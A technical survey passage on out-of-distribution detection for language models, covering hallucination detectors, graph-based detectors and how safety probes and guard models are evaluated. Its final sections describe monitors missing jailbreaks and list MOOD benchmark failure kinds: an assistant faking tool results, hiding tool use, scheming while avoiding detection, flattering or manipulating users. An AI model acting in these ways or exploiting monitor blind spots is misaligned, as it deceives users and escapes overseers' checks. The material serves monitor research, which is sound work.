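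A language model with broad pretraining has learned more than what separates the known labels, contrary to the premise of the argument about cats and dogs. It has trained on text about both tenancies and kettles, so its hidden representations can separate the two without a label for housing. Li and colleagues partly concede this for images. Detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included pictures like the OOD ones, and they say that this softens the problem. The results with unmodified RoBERTa are the text equivalent. Fine-tuning can bring the problem back by teaching the model to ignore distinctions that its labels don't need.

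The problem of choosing relevant directions also applies to text. Unmodified RoBERTa scored 55.0 on new headline categories with Mahalanobis distance, and fine-tuning on the familiar categories raised this to 87.7. A plausible explanation is that the original representations already contained the topic, but differences in style and wording obscured it, and training on category labels gave it more weight. A shop can similarly decide which differences it cares about and train on labels that reflect them.

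Mistaking label uncertainty for unfamiliarity is probably a bigger problem with generative models. Each next token is a label, and an ordinary request for gift ideas allows many good next tokens, so a model can be uncertain which to choose even when the request is familiar.

The objection to generative models applies to perplexity but much less to the likelihood ratio between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy. Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. The ratio comes close to doing this when the OOD inputs resemble general text, but the misspelt spam did not resemble it.

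Li and colleagues also write that the user ultimately decides what counts as OOD. Their critique therefore applies most strongly to the claim that one score can detect every kind of novelty. It applies less to a shop that lists the off-topic requests it expects, collects examples and checks that its detector ranks them correctly, although, as with the hamsters, the detector may still fail on requests the shop didn't think of.

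### From OOD detection to hallucination detection

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD detectors to find a language model's wrong answers rather than out-of-distribution inputs. It treats each next-token prediction as a classification with the vocabulary as the labels, then applies two detectors designed for ordinary classifiers.

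One of them, *NCI*, measures how closely the hidden representation points towards the last-layer weights of the likeliest token. The other, *fDBD*, measures how far the representation would have to move before another token became likelier. For likeliest token a and alternative c, it uses

distance = (logit of a − logit of c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖

where w_a and w_c are the tokens' weights in the last layer. If the logits are 12 and 10 and the weights are 4 apart, the distance is 0.5. The detector divides this by the distance between the representation and the average training representation, then averages over the alternatives. A low value means that the model was close to choosing something else.

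Moving these detectors to a language model took three changes:

1. Nobody can readily average the representations of a huge or closed training corpus. Liu and colleagues replace that average with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they calculate from the last layer alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, this point is simply zero.
2. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant at any given step, so fDBD uses only the k likeliest alternatives. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC was 68.2 with the whole vocabulary and 69.2 with the top 1,000.
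3. A reply has many tokens, so the detector averages the scores over all of them. This also worked when the model sampled its tokens at random instead of always taking the likeliest.

The table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones. GSM8K and AQuA are sets of mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was computed from only three sampled answers per question.

| Model | Score | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
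|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Semantic entropy | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | fDBD | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 59.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | fDBD | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Perplexity | 58.4 | 76.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3-32B | fDBD | 65.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 |

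fDBD consistently outperforms perplexity and adds less than a millisecond per token to a generation time of about 32 milliseconds. Its advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long. At an AUROC between 65 and 81, many wrong answers still score as well as right ones.

These results show that steps from an OOD detector can help find errors, but not that the questions the models got wrong were OOD. Liu and colleagues label an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect, and in each test the right and wrong answers are to questions from the same dataset. One GSM8K problem asks how much a woman earns by selling the duck eggs she has left after using some for breakfast and baking. A model can get the subtraction wrong even though the problem is ordinary.

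The analogy with OOD detection is also loose. An image classifier always mislabels an image from an unknown class, because the right label isn't one of its options. A language model's vocabulary contains the tokens for the right answer, so a wrong answer must have another cause, such as a faulty step in the reasoning.

The detectors also have no information about familiar inputs, because the first change removed the only quantity that came from training data. When Liu and colleagues restored some of this information by using the average representation of CommonsenseQA training questions, NCI's AUROC fell from 66.1 to 62.8. Both detectors measure how strongly the model favored the tokens it chose. To test whether that also tracks unfamiliarity, researchers would have to add questions from other sources and compare the scores separately for right and wrong answers.

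## How graph-based detectors differ

Almost every detector described so far scores one text at a time. Graph-based detectors also use a *graph*, which is a set of *nodes* with *links* between some pairs of them. In work on language models, "graph" refers to three very different things.

| Nodes | Links | What the graph can help detect |
|---|---|---|
| Input texts | Citations, replies or shared purchases | Unusual texts, and ordinary texts in unusual places |
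| The tokens of one text | How strongly a language model relates one token to another | Unusual structure within a text |
| Several answers to one prompt | Similarity of meaning | Disagreement among the answers |

A graph of answers refines semantic entropy by giving the link between two answers a weight from 0 to 1, instead of putting them either in the same group or in different groups. Suppose the shop's assistant answers one warranty question three times, with "Yes, for two years", "Yes, if you have the receipt" and "No". The link between the two yeses might get a weight of 0.7, and their links to "No" might get 0.1 and 0.2. The average weight is 0.33, so a disagreement score of 1 minus the average is 0.67. Like semantic entropy, this score measures how much a model's outputs vary, which is weak evidence of whether the input is new.

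Graphs of input texts and graphs of tokens do bear on novelty. AUROCs in this section are out of 100.

### Ordinary texts in unusual places

A network of linked texts is called a *text-attributed graph*. Examples include scientific papers that cite each other and product descriptions linked by what customers buy together. A detector that treats the texts as independent ignores the links, so it misses anomalies that exist only in them.

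In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) swapped texts between nodes to create anomalies in which a node's text doesn't match its connections. One of their networks is Cora, which contains 2,708 computer science papers and their citations. After a swap, a paper on genetic algorithms might have the citations of a paper on reinforcement learning. The researchers compare this to a hijacked social media account that starts posting out of character.

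Swapping papers leaves the collection of texts unchanged, so a detector that uses only the texts can do no better than chance. A detector that also used the citations reached an AUROC of 90.5 when the swapped papers were from different subjects, but only 54.2 when they were from the same subject, because one paper on genetic algorithms fits quite well among the citations of another.

Links can also help when a text contains too little information to judge. "Does that apply to the flat as well?" could come from a shopper asking about delivery or a tenant asking about a lease. The earlier messages in the thread would probably show which.

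### Graph neural networks in brief

A *graph neural network* (GNN) classifies each node using its own content and that of its neighbours. Each node starts with a vector that represents its text. Each layer takes a weighted average of the node's vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one logit per class.

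If a paper has the vector (1, 0) and cites two papers with the vector (0, 1), the equally weighted average of the three is (0.33, 0.67). After one layer, the paper's vector is therefore closer to those of the papers it cites than to the one for its own text. A second layer adds information from the neighbours' neighbours.

Older GNNs often represented a text by the words it contains. Wang and colleagues instead used a small language model with 22.7 million parameters, which turns each text into 384 numbers and stays fixed while the GNN trains.

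### Spreading energy along the links

Because a GNN produces logits, one can compute the energy score from them in the usual way. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, add a step that they call energy propagation. Their method, *GNNSafe*, assumes that linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions. If that is true, the neighbours' energies are further evidence about the node, and it makes sense to average them in:

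new energy = α × own energy + (1 − α) × average energy of the neighbours

The setting α lies between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues usually set it to 0.5 and applied the formula twice to every node. Applying the formula requires no further training.

Suppose the shop links messages in the same thread and flags any message with an energy above −3. "Can my landlord return to the flat while I am away?" gets an energy of −4, because it resembles a request to return something. The other messages in the thread concern a deposit and a broken boiler, and their energies average −1. With α = 0.5, the new energy is

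0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−1) = −2.5

This is above −3, so propagation has corrected a mistake. Now suppose the tenant also bought a kettle from the shop, and the message with an energy of −4 is "Can I return the kettle?" Nothing in the formula distinguishes this case from the first, so the calculation is identical and the shop's detector flags a routine request.

Propagation can also hide an OOD message. Suppose the landlord question has an energy of −1 and arrives in a long thread of ordinary messages with energies of −4. The first propagation step lowers the question's energy to −2.5, which the detector still flags. If the ordinary messages stay near −4, the second step lowers it to about −3.25, and the detector misses the question.

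### How alike do neighbours have to be?

Averaging reduces random variation in the energies, but it also makes the energies of familiar and OOD nodes more similar wherever those nodes are linked.

For example, suppose that node energies are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −4 for familiar nodes, a mean of −1 for OOD nodes, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. The AUROC without propagation is 85.6. If every node has four neighbours, one propagation step with α = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to about 1.12. The gap between the two means then depends on how many of a node's neighbours are the same kind as the node, familiar or OOD.

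| Neighbours of the same kind | Gap between the averages | AUROC after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 3.00 | 97.1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2.25 | 92.3 |
| 2 of 4 | 1.50 | 82.9 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 68.2 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 50.0 |

In this example, propagation helps when three of the four neighbours are alike and slightly hurts when only two are. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a GNN has already mixed the neighbours' information into each node's logits, so the errors in those logits are not independent.

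Wu and colleagues prove that a step lowers a node's energy if its neighbours' average is lower, and raises it if their average is higher. This is true of any weighted average, whether or not the neighbours are of the same kind, so it doesn't show that detection improves. They also describe the step as moving a node towards the majority of its neighbours, but a single extreme value can pull the average away from the majority. For example, three neighbours at −4 and one at 8 average −1.

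More steps bring in more distant nodes, and eventually all the energies become similar. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 64, the AUROC rose and then fell.

### GNNSafe's first tests

Wu and colleagues compared plain energy with GNNSafe on five networks. The table gives some of the AUROCs. The scores in both columns come from the same kind of GNN, trained without OOD examples.

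| Network | OOD nodes | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch (users) | Five other Twitch networks | 51.2 | 66.8 |
| Arxiv (papers) | Papers published after 2017 | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Cora (papers) | Network with random links | 71.7 | 87.5 |
| Cora | Network with blended node features | 86.2 | 93.4 |
| Cora | Held-out subjects | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Amazon (products) | Held-out product types | 93.8 | 97.4 |

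Propagation helped in every test, but some of the tests were unusually favourable to it. In the Twitch test and the two altered versions of Cora, the OOD nodes formed a separate network, so every neighbour of an OOD node was also OOD. Holding out subjects makes a harder test because papers on new and familiar subjects cite each other. In that test on Cora, propagation brought an improvement of only 1.4 points, although there was also less room to improve on plain energy.

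Training on OOD examples made a larger difference on Twitch. When Wu and colleagues also trained the model to assign high energy to one of the other Twitch networks, GNNSafe's AUROC rose to 95.4. Plain energy with the same OOD examples reached 84.5.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

The energy score combines all sources of uncertainty into one number. Some graph methods instead predict a Dirichlet distribution for each node, as Prior Networks do for each input, and compute separate measures of uncertainty from it. In 2020, Zhao, Chen and colleagues introduced one such method, GKDE, in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*.

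Their approach distinguishes *vacuity*, the measure of missing evidence that IB-EDL uses for language models, from *dissonance*, which is high when plenty of evidence supports different labels. With three labels, a node with no evidence has a vacuity of 1. A node with evidence (10, 10, 0) has the parameters (11, 11, 1) and a vacuity of 3/23, or 0.13, but its dissonance is high. The classifier is unsure about both nodes, but only the one with no evidence looks unfamiliar, so vacuity is the more natural OOD score.

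*Graph Posterior Networks*, introduced by Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues in 2021, estimate a node's evidence from how common similar nodes were in training, then spread that evidence along the links. This can turn uncertainty from missing evidence into uncertainty from conflicting evidence. Suppose a paper founds a new field, so its own text provides no evidence for any of the three known subjects. Half of its citations go to papers with evidence (20, 0, 0) and half to papers with (0, 20, 0). The neighbours' average is (10, 10, 0), and giving it half the weight leaves the new paper with (5, 5, 0). Its vacuity falls from 1 to 3/13, or 0.23, and it now looks like a familiar paper that spans two subjects.

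The same change would be an improvement for a short or badly written paper on a known subject. Borrowing evidence from neighbours therefore has the same weakness as borrowing energy, since both depend on the neighbours being alike.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, neither GKDE nor the Graph Posterior Network beat GNNSafe. On the version of Cora with random links, GKDE scored 68.6, the Graph Posterior Network 77.5, and GNNSafe 87.5. On held-out Cora subjects, the scores were 57.2, 90.3, and 92.8, respectively. The Graph Posterior Network ran out of memory when tested on Arxiv with a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

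### Eleven networks and four kinds of shift

Wang and colleagues tested propagation much more widely, with a benchmark called TextTopoOOD. It covers 11 networks of papers, products, encyclopedia articles and social media posts, and four kinds of shift:

- *Attribute shifts* change the texts or their vectors and leave the links alone.
- *Structural shifts* rewire the links, reconnect nodes by similarity or swap texts between nodes.
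- *Label shifts* hold out some classes, which a language model selected to be either similar to the remaining ones or different from them. There is also a random selection.
- *Domain shifts* use a property of the data, such as a paper's year.

They also introduced a detector, *TNT-OOD*, which learns one representation from a node's text and another from its surroundings in the network. Its score is high when the energy is high or the two representations do not match. It also uses propagation. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the shifts tested on a network.

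| Network | Energy | GNNSafe | TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 71.2 | 84.3 | 88.8 |
| WikiCS (encyclopedia articles) | 73.6 | 85.5 | 89.9 |
| Arxiv (papers) | 77.0 | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| History books | 74.0 | 57.3 | 72.6 |
| Photography products | 74.2 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| Computer products | 66.9 | 60.0 | 69.7 |

Propagation raised the average on six of the 11 networks and lowered it on five, including all four product networks. These results are much less favourable than those in the original tests.

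Averages hide even larger differences between shifts. On Arxiv, the results were:

| Shift on Arxiv | Mahalanobis | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rewiring of the citations | 99.4 | 95.6 | 9.9 |
| Mild blending of text vectors | 89.9 | 71.1 | 45.0 |
| Synonyms and typing errors | 11.1 | 85.1 | 50.2 |
| Papers from 2019–2020 | 42.6 | 65.1 | 75.5 |

An AUROC of 9.9 means that propagation almost completely reversed a good ranking. Reversing the score again would raise the AUROC to 90.1, but the detector would then fail on recent papers, which GNNSafe ranked correctly. Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on rewired citations, but its ranking was almost completely reversed on misspelt text.

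Links between familiar and OOD nodes can't explain the reversal, because the rewired papers formed their own copy of the network and had only each other as neighbours. A possible cause is nodes with few or no links, because software often treats the average of no neighbours as zero. An isolated node with an energy of −8 would then rise to −4, −2 and −1 over the three steps that Wang and colleagues used, and would look very unusual whatever its text. If the familiar test papers had fewer links than the rewired ones, this could reverse the ranking. It would also fit the better result on papers from 2019–2020, which had had little time to collect citations. Whatever caused the reversal on Arxiv, isolated nodes should keep their original energy when the formula is used.

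In the synonym test, Wang and colleagues replaced every eligible word for which they found a synonym and added a typing error to each replacement. The test therefore measures detection of garbled text at least as much as detection of changes in vocabulary.

Comparing text with its surroundings helped even without propagation. On the history books, TNT-OOD without propagation scored 88.5, compared with 74.0 for energy. But on Arxiv it scored 78.0, only a point more than energy. TNT-OOD also requires more computation than GNNSafe. On Arxiv, it trained in 276 seconds and used 16.0 gigabytes of memory, while GNNSafe trained in 15 seconds and used 3.2 gigabytes. Once trained, both scored the network in less than a second.

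### Language models as judges and as labellers

A language model can judge a linked text directly. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of familiar classes and asked them to choose one or answer that none fitted. The models gave a decision instead of a score, so the researchers set TNT-OOD to accept the same share of familiar texts as the models did. The table shows the share of OOD texts that each method then missed.

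| Network | Language model | Missed by the language model | Missed by TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GPT-4o mini | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Cora | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.6% | 17.3% |
| WikiCS | GPT-4o mini | 51.3% | 30.4% |
| WikiCS | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.3% | 24.4% |

TNT-OOD had training labels and links, while the language models saw only each text and the class names. Both language models are also well behind current ones. The results show that a trained graph detector could beat a cheap language model in 2025, but not how much of the difference came from the graph.

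Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Both Topology and Text Matter*, use a language model to find OOD training examples instead. Their method, *LG-Plug*, can be added to an existing graph detector:

1. Train a text encoder and a GNN to give the same node similar vectors.
2. Sort the unlabelled nodes into clusters, and keep the texts nearest each cluster's centre.
3. Show a language model a few texts from a cluster, one at a time. It assigns each text to a known category or invents a new one.
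4. Repeat until a whole batch gets the same category or the number of attempts reaches a limit.
5. If the commonest categories include none of the familiar ones, use the cluster's newly categorised texts as OOD examples.
6. Train the graph detector to give these examples high scores and familiar nodes low ones.

Clustering is meant to prevent mistakes that come from judging texts one at a time. A language model might misclassify one unusual paper on a familiar subject as new, but it is less likely to make this mistake with a group of similar papers.

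Zhu and colleagues tested LG-Plug on held-out classes in six networks. GRASP adds links to the graph before propagating scores. LLMGuard uses a language model to generate OOD classes and examples from the names of the familiar classes.

| Detector | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | WikiCS | History books | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 82.9 | 80.6 | 44.1 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| GNNSafe | 89.8 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 82.8 | 88.0 |
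| GRASP | 94.0 | 83.5 | 88.1 | 93.5 | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| LLMGuard | 89.7 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| GNNSafe with LG-Plug | 95.2 | 88.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 84.3 | 93.7 |
| GRASP with LG-Plug | 95.9 | 90.4 | 94.6 | 97.3 | 89.6 | 95.6 |

ODIN, a detector designed for independent inputs, has a higher AUROC than the graph method GNNSafe on CiteSeer and the history books, so the figures don't quite support Zhu and colleagues' claim that graph methods consistently beat such detectors. GRASP had a higher AUROC than all three earlier methods based on language models on every network, which suggests that using the links well helped more than a language model's guesses about what might be OOD. However, LLMGuard missed a slightly smaller share of OOD nodes than GRASP on CiteSeer and the history books.

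LG-Plug improved both graph detectors on every network. On Arxiv, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar papers, it reduced the share of OOD papers that GNNSafe missed from 60.8% to 21.4%. Without the filter that keeps only texts near a cluster's centre, GNNSafe with LG-Plug scored 87.2 on Arxiv, slightly below GNNSafe alone, although it still missed fewer OOD papers at that threshold.

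The method needs fairly little computation because the language model processes only a sample of the texts. Zhu and colleagues typically used up to 40 clusters and up to five texts per batch, or at most 200 texts per round. Language processing took 70 seconds on Cora, compared with 295 and 324 seconds for two methods that label randomly chosen nodes, and 5,400 seconds for LLMGuard.

The unlabelled nodes that LG-Plug searches for training examples contain the same hidden classes that the detector then has to find. On Cora, for example, the detector could train on papers about genetic algorithms before being tested on others about the same subject. That is realistic for a shop that wants to sort a backlog of messages, but these results don't show how well the detector would handle a subject that first appears after training.

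The two papers also report very different results for GNNSafe on Arxiv, with an AUROC of 88.0 for held-out subjects and an average of 37.1 in TextTopoOOD. Both results can be right because the papers test different shifts. A detector's results on a network are therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle an untested kind of shift on that network.

### The shape of attention

A graph can be built from a single text, even one with no links to other texts. A language model's *attention heads* calculate how much each token should draw on every other token, and for each token these attention weights add up to 1. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) turns the weights into a graph by setting the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the larger of the two weights between them, so two tokens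 are close together if either attends strongly to the other.

They described each graph with *persistent homology*, which records how its shape changes as one gradually adds longer links. Suppose a text has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with these distances:

| Pair | AB | BC | CD | DA | AC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 0, there are four separate pieces, A, B, C and D. Raising it to 0.1 joins A and B, 0.2 adds C and 0.3 adds D, leaving one piece. At 0.4, the link between D and A closes a loop with a hole in the middle. At 0.8, the link between A and C divides the loop into two triangles, which the method treats as solid, so the hole disappears. Features that last over a wide range of thresholds are supposed to reflect real structure, and those that last over a narrow range are more likely to be noise.

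Entropy can summarise the lifetimes. The three pieces lasted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the total, and the entropy of these shares is 1.01. Pollano and colleagues computed this entropy and two measures of size for pieces, holes and two kinds of higher-dimensional gap, which makes 12 numbers per attention head. Their model, BERT, has 144 heads, so each text has 1,728 numbers. The OOD score is the distance from these numbers to those of familiar texts.

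The familiar texts were HuffPost articles on politics and entertainment. The comparison method represented each text by BERT's vector for a special token at its start, as is common. The AUROCs below use nearest-neighbour distance.

| OOD texts | Attention shape | Text vector | Attention shape, fine-tuned | Text vector, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (far) | 94.0 | 68.0 | 95.8 | 77.1 |
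| CNN and Daily Mail news (near) | 57.2 | 87.5 | 55.1 | 94.7 |
| HuffPost business news (new topic) | 52.7 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 88.4 |

The shape of attention was much better than text vectors at detecting film reviews, but close to useless on other news. Pollano and colleagues examined individual texts to find out why. The reviews that stood out most had odd layouts, such as long rows of dots or the word "Laugh" repeated between asterisks. The news articles the method missed resembled HuffPost articles in sentence structure and length but had unrelated content. For example, the nearest neighbour of an article about a sandstorm was one on cuts to foreign food aid. The text vectors had the opposite weakness and often placed film reviews next to entertainment news.

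Length may explain part of the success on film reviews. A text with n tokens starts as n pieces, and n − 1 of them disappear, so the entropy of their lifetimes is at most ln(n − 1), or 3.4 for 30 tokens and 5.7 for 300. Full film reviews are much longer than a news headline with a short summary, so a detector that only counted tokens might also have separated them.

The text vectors were also a weak baseline. BERT's developers warned that the special token's vector does not meaningfully summarize a text without fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues tested an unmodified RoBERTa, and it detected far-OOD texts almost perfectly.

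These results come from an early model, and they support treating attention shape as a possible supplement to a topic detector. In principle, the method works on any model with several attention heads, but it scales badly to long prompts. A 10,000-token prompt has about 50 million token pairs per head, and fast software for running current models often avoids storing the full set of attention weights. Pollano and colleagues suggest combining structural and semantic features, which would make more sense for detecting machine-generated clutter or strange formatting than for noticing that a customer has changed the subject.

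### When a deployment has usable links

Links are most useful when somebody made them for a reason that the text alone doesn't reveal. An author cites a paper because they judge it related to their own, and a user replies to a message to continue a conversation. A shop could link messages in the same thread or about the same order. A legal research assistant could use the citations between cases.

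Links from document retrieval need more caution. Many assistants search for relevant documents before they answer, so an operator could link two messages if the search retrieved the same document for both. But a retrieval system usually returns its best match even if nothing matches well. It might retrieve the shop's returns policy for the landlord question, which would link that question to hundreds of ordinary messages and lower its energy. If the search compares text vectors, the links also duplicate information that a nearest-neighbour detector would get from the same vectors.

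The first message in a thread has no neighbours, and later replies can't inform a decision the system has to make immediately. In their tests on later papers, Wang and colleagues allowed only citations that existed by the end of each period. A fair test for a shop would similarly use only the links available when each message arrived. A user may also control the links, and could send several ordinary questions before an unusual one to make the thread look familiar.

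The amount of computation depends on whether the links already exist. Storing citations or thread numbers takes little space, and averaging energies takes one addition per link. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GNNSafe scored Arxiv's 169,343 papers, linked by 1.17 million citations, in 0.76 seconds. Building links from similarity takes more computation, because checking every pair requires about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 messages and about 500 billion for a million. Wang and colleagues had to use approximations for their larger networks. Comparing one new message with 10,000 stored vectors is still quick.

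An operator may not need to train a GNN. Wu and colleagues also applied propagation to a classifier that ignored the links. On Cora, GNNs generally detected OOD nodes much better than this classifier, but propagation made it competitive with them for one of the three kinds of OOD data. The shop could therefore start by computing energies with its existing message classifier and averaging them within each thread, though a GNN might do better. Before doing so, it should have somebody label a few hundred linked pairs of messages, including enough off-topic ones, and count how often off-topic messages are linked to each other. If off-topic messages are mostly linked to ordinary requests, the shop is better off with the original energies.

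## Testing a detector on unforeseen failures

Nobody can collect examples of a failure that nobody has thought of. Testers therefore take some kinds of input they already know about, keep them out of everything the detector learns from, and see whether it flags them. A sound test of this sort has seven steps:

1. Fix the reference data before looking at any results.
2. Hold out whole kinds of input, not random examples of each kind.
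3. Choose every setting, including the threshold, without using the held-out inputs.
4. Search the training data for examples of the held-out kinds.
5. Check whether something trivial, such as length, separates the test inputs from the reference data.
6. Include inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless.
7. Report the result for each test set separately.

Skipping a step usually makes a detector look better than it is. For example, suppose the shop skips the first step, and its detector flags 50 of 1,000 ordinary messages, including all 30 about gift cards. If the shop then decides that gift cards were never part of the reference distribution, those 30 false alarms count as correct detections. The false positive rate falls from 5% to about 2%, although the detector hasn't changed.

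### Holding out whole kinds of input

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of the second step on probes that detect malicious prompts. Probes are simple classifiers that take a language model's hidden representations as input. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, each round trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both parts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 this way. When Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

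The gap can be much larger when the training data contains fewer kinds of input. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary instructions. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but it caught only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a classifier trained without certain risk topics did about as well on them, in three of four cases, as one trained on everything. But all the topics came from one dataset, so the held-out prompts probably still resembled the training prompts in style and format.

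### Tuning and leakage

Researchers have to choose a detector's settings, such as which layer to read or how many neighbours to count. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and chance moves each measurement by about 0.03. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.76 on average, but the same setting will score about 0.70 on a new kind of input.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test that uses three image datasets. The first supplies familiar images, the second supplies OOD examples for choosing the detector's threshold, and the third supplies different OOD examples for testing it. They ran every combination of their datasets and found that the usual tests, which use only two datasets, gave more optimistic results.

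The choice of tuning set can also change which detector ranks best. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found this in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* when they tuned the same image detectors on different OOD sets. Their alternative needs no outside data. They remove some classes from the training set, train a new classifier without them, and tune the detector to flag the removed classes. They repeat this with other classes and average the results. For detectors with many settings, this method worked better than tuning on random noise or adversarial images, but it made little difference for those with few. The shop could do the same by training a classifier on orders and products only, then tuning its detector to flag messages about returns.

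Leakage also inflates results. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures of the kinds it trained on and 30% of failures of new kinds. If a fifth of the supposedly new test failures are of kinds it trained on, its measured recall is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

### Giveaways

A detector can also pass a test by using a difference unrelated to the failure. In Fomin's experiment, a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was enough to label those prompts correctly. This can't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of test, because the gap was still 12.5 points on datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts.

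To test whether probes rely on superficial cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep the sentence pattern, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama-3.1-8B probe still flagged about 79% of the harmless versions of prompts from one dataset. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the probe flagged only 4%.

A simple check is to train a model on word counts or length alone and measure how well it separates the test inputs from the reference data. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the word-count model scored 99.6 out of 100 at separating familiar classes of Wikipedia text from new ones, but only 72.0 on news headlines. The headlines are therefore a more informative test of whether a detector can pick up more than differences in vocabulary.

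### Harmless inputs and averages

A detector that flags everything unfamiliar will catch every OOD failure, so recall means little unless the test also contains harmless OOD inputs. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

An average score can hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. Fomin's probe caught 98.9% of one set of attacks embedded in tool outputs when it used Llama-3.1-8B, but none of them when it used Qwen-3.5-2B, even though the Qwen probe's overall AUROC was still 0.829.

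### Why production models are hard to test

Suppose a commercial *guard model*, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, catches 95% of a new set of jailbreaks. It may have generalised from other attacks, or its developer may have trained it on jailbreaks very similar to these. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what the training data covered.

For their MOOD benchmark, Feng and colleagues train their own guards on data that leaves out well-known failures, so they can test the guards on those failures. The alternative is to look for failures that existing guards have never encountered, but they point out that finding several is a research project in itself. Developers would also probably train the next generation of models on these failures, so they would be useful for testing only for a while.

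### How MOOD works

The main training set has 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to assistants, and had a language model write replies with a specified level of harm. A second model then scored how harmful each reply actually was. Another set has 533,620 general instruction-following examples. A monitor may use only these two sets and a pretrained model.

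Each of the seven test sets contains one kind of failure that the training data excludes. The first four sets have unusual prompts, while the last three have ordinary prompts but unusual replies.

| Test set | What goes wrong | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The assistant complies with a disguised harmful request | 583 |
| Missing tools | It pretends that a failed or impossible tool call worked | 1,458 |
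| Hidden tool use | It uses a tool for its own ends and doesn't tell the user | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | It writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |
| Scheming | It plans towards a harmful goal while avoiding detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | It flatters the user instead of telling the truth | 2,203 |
| Controlling | It steers the user towards self-defeating actions | 1,499 |

To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each failure and had it search samples of the training data. Most failures matched under 2% of the guard's training conversations, but "controlling" matched 7.8%. They attribute most matches to the language model's mistakes. Even so, the guard did far better on this set than on any other held-out one, which is what leakage would produce. Feng and colleagues also compared the conversations' lengths and reading levels, which overlapped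 enough that neither would reveal the correct label.

### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues combine a guard's score with an OOD detector's score as

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

The weight λ is needed because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances here typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard's logits are much smaller. If λ is too small, the OOD score has no effect, and if λ is too large, the guard's logits have little effect.

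They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on *familiar* unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, so no OOD example influences the choice. The invented scores below illustrate this for an operator who tolerates no false alarms and so flags only conversations that score above every safe one.

| Conversation | Guard | OOD | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first | 1 | 60 | 1 | 7 | 31 |
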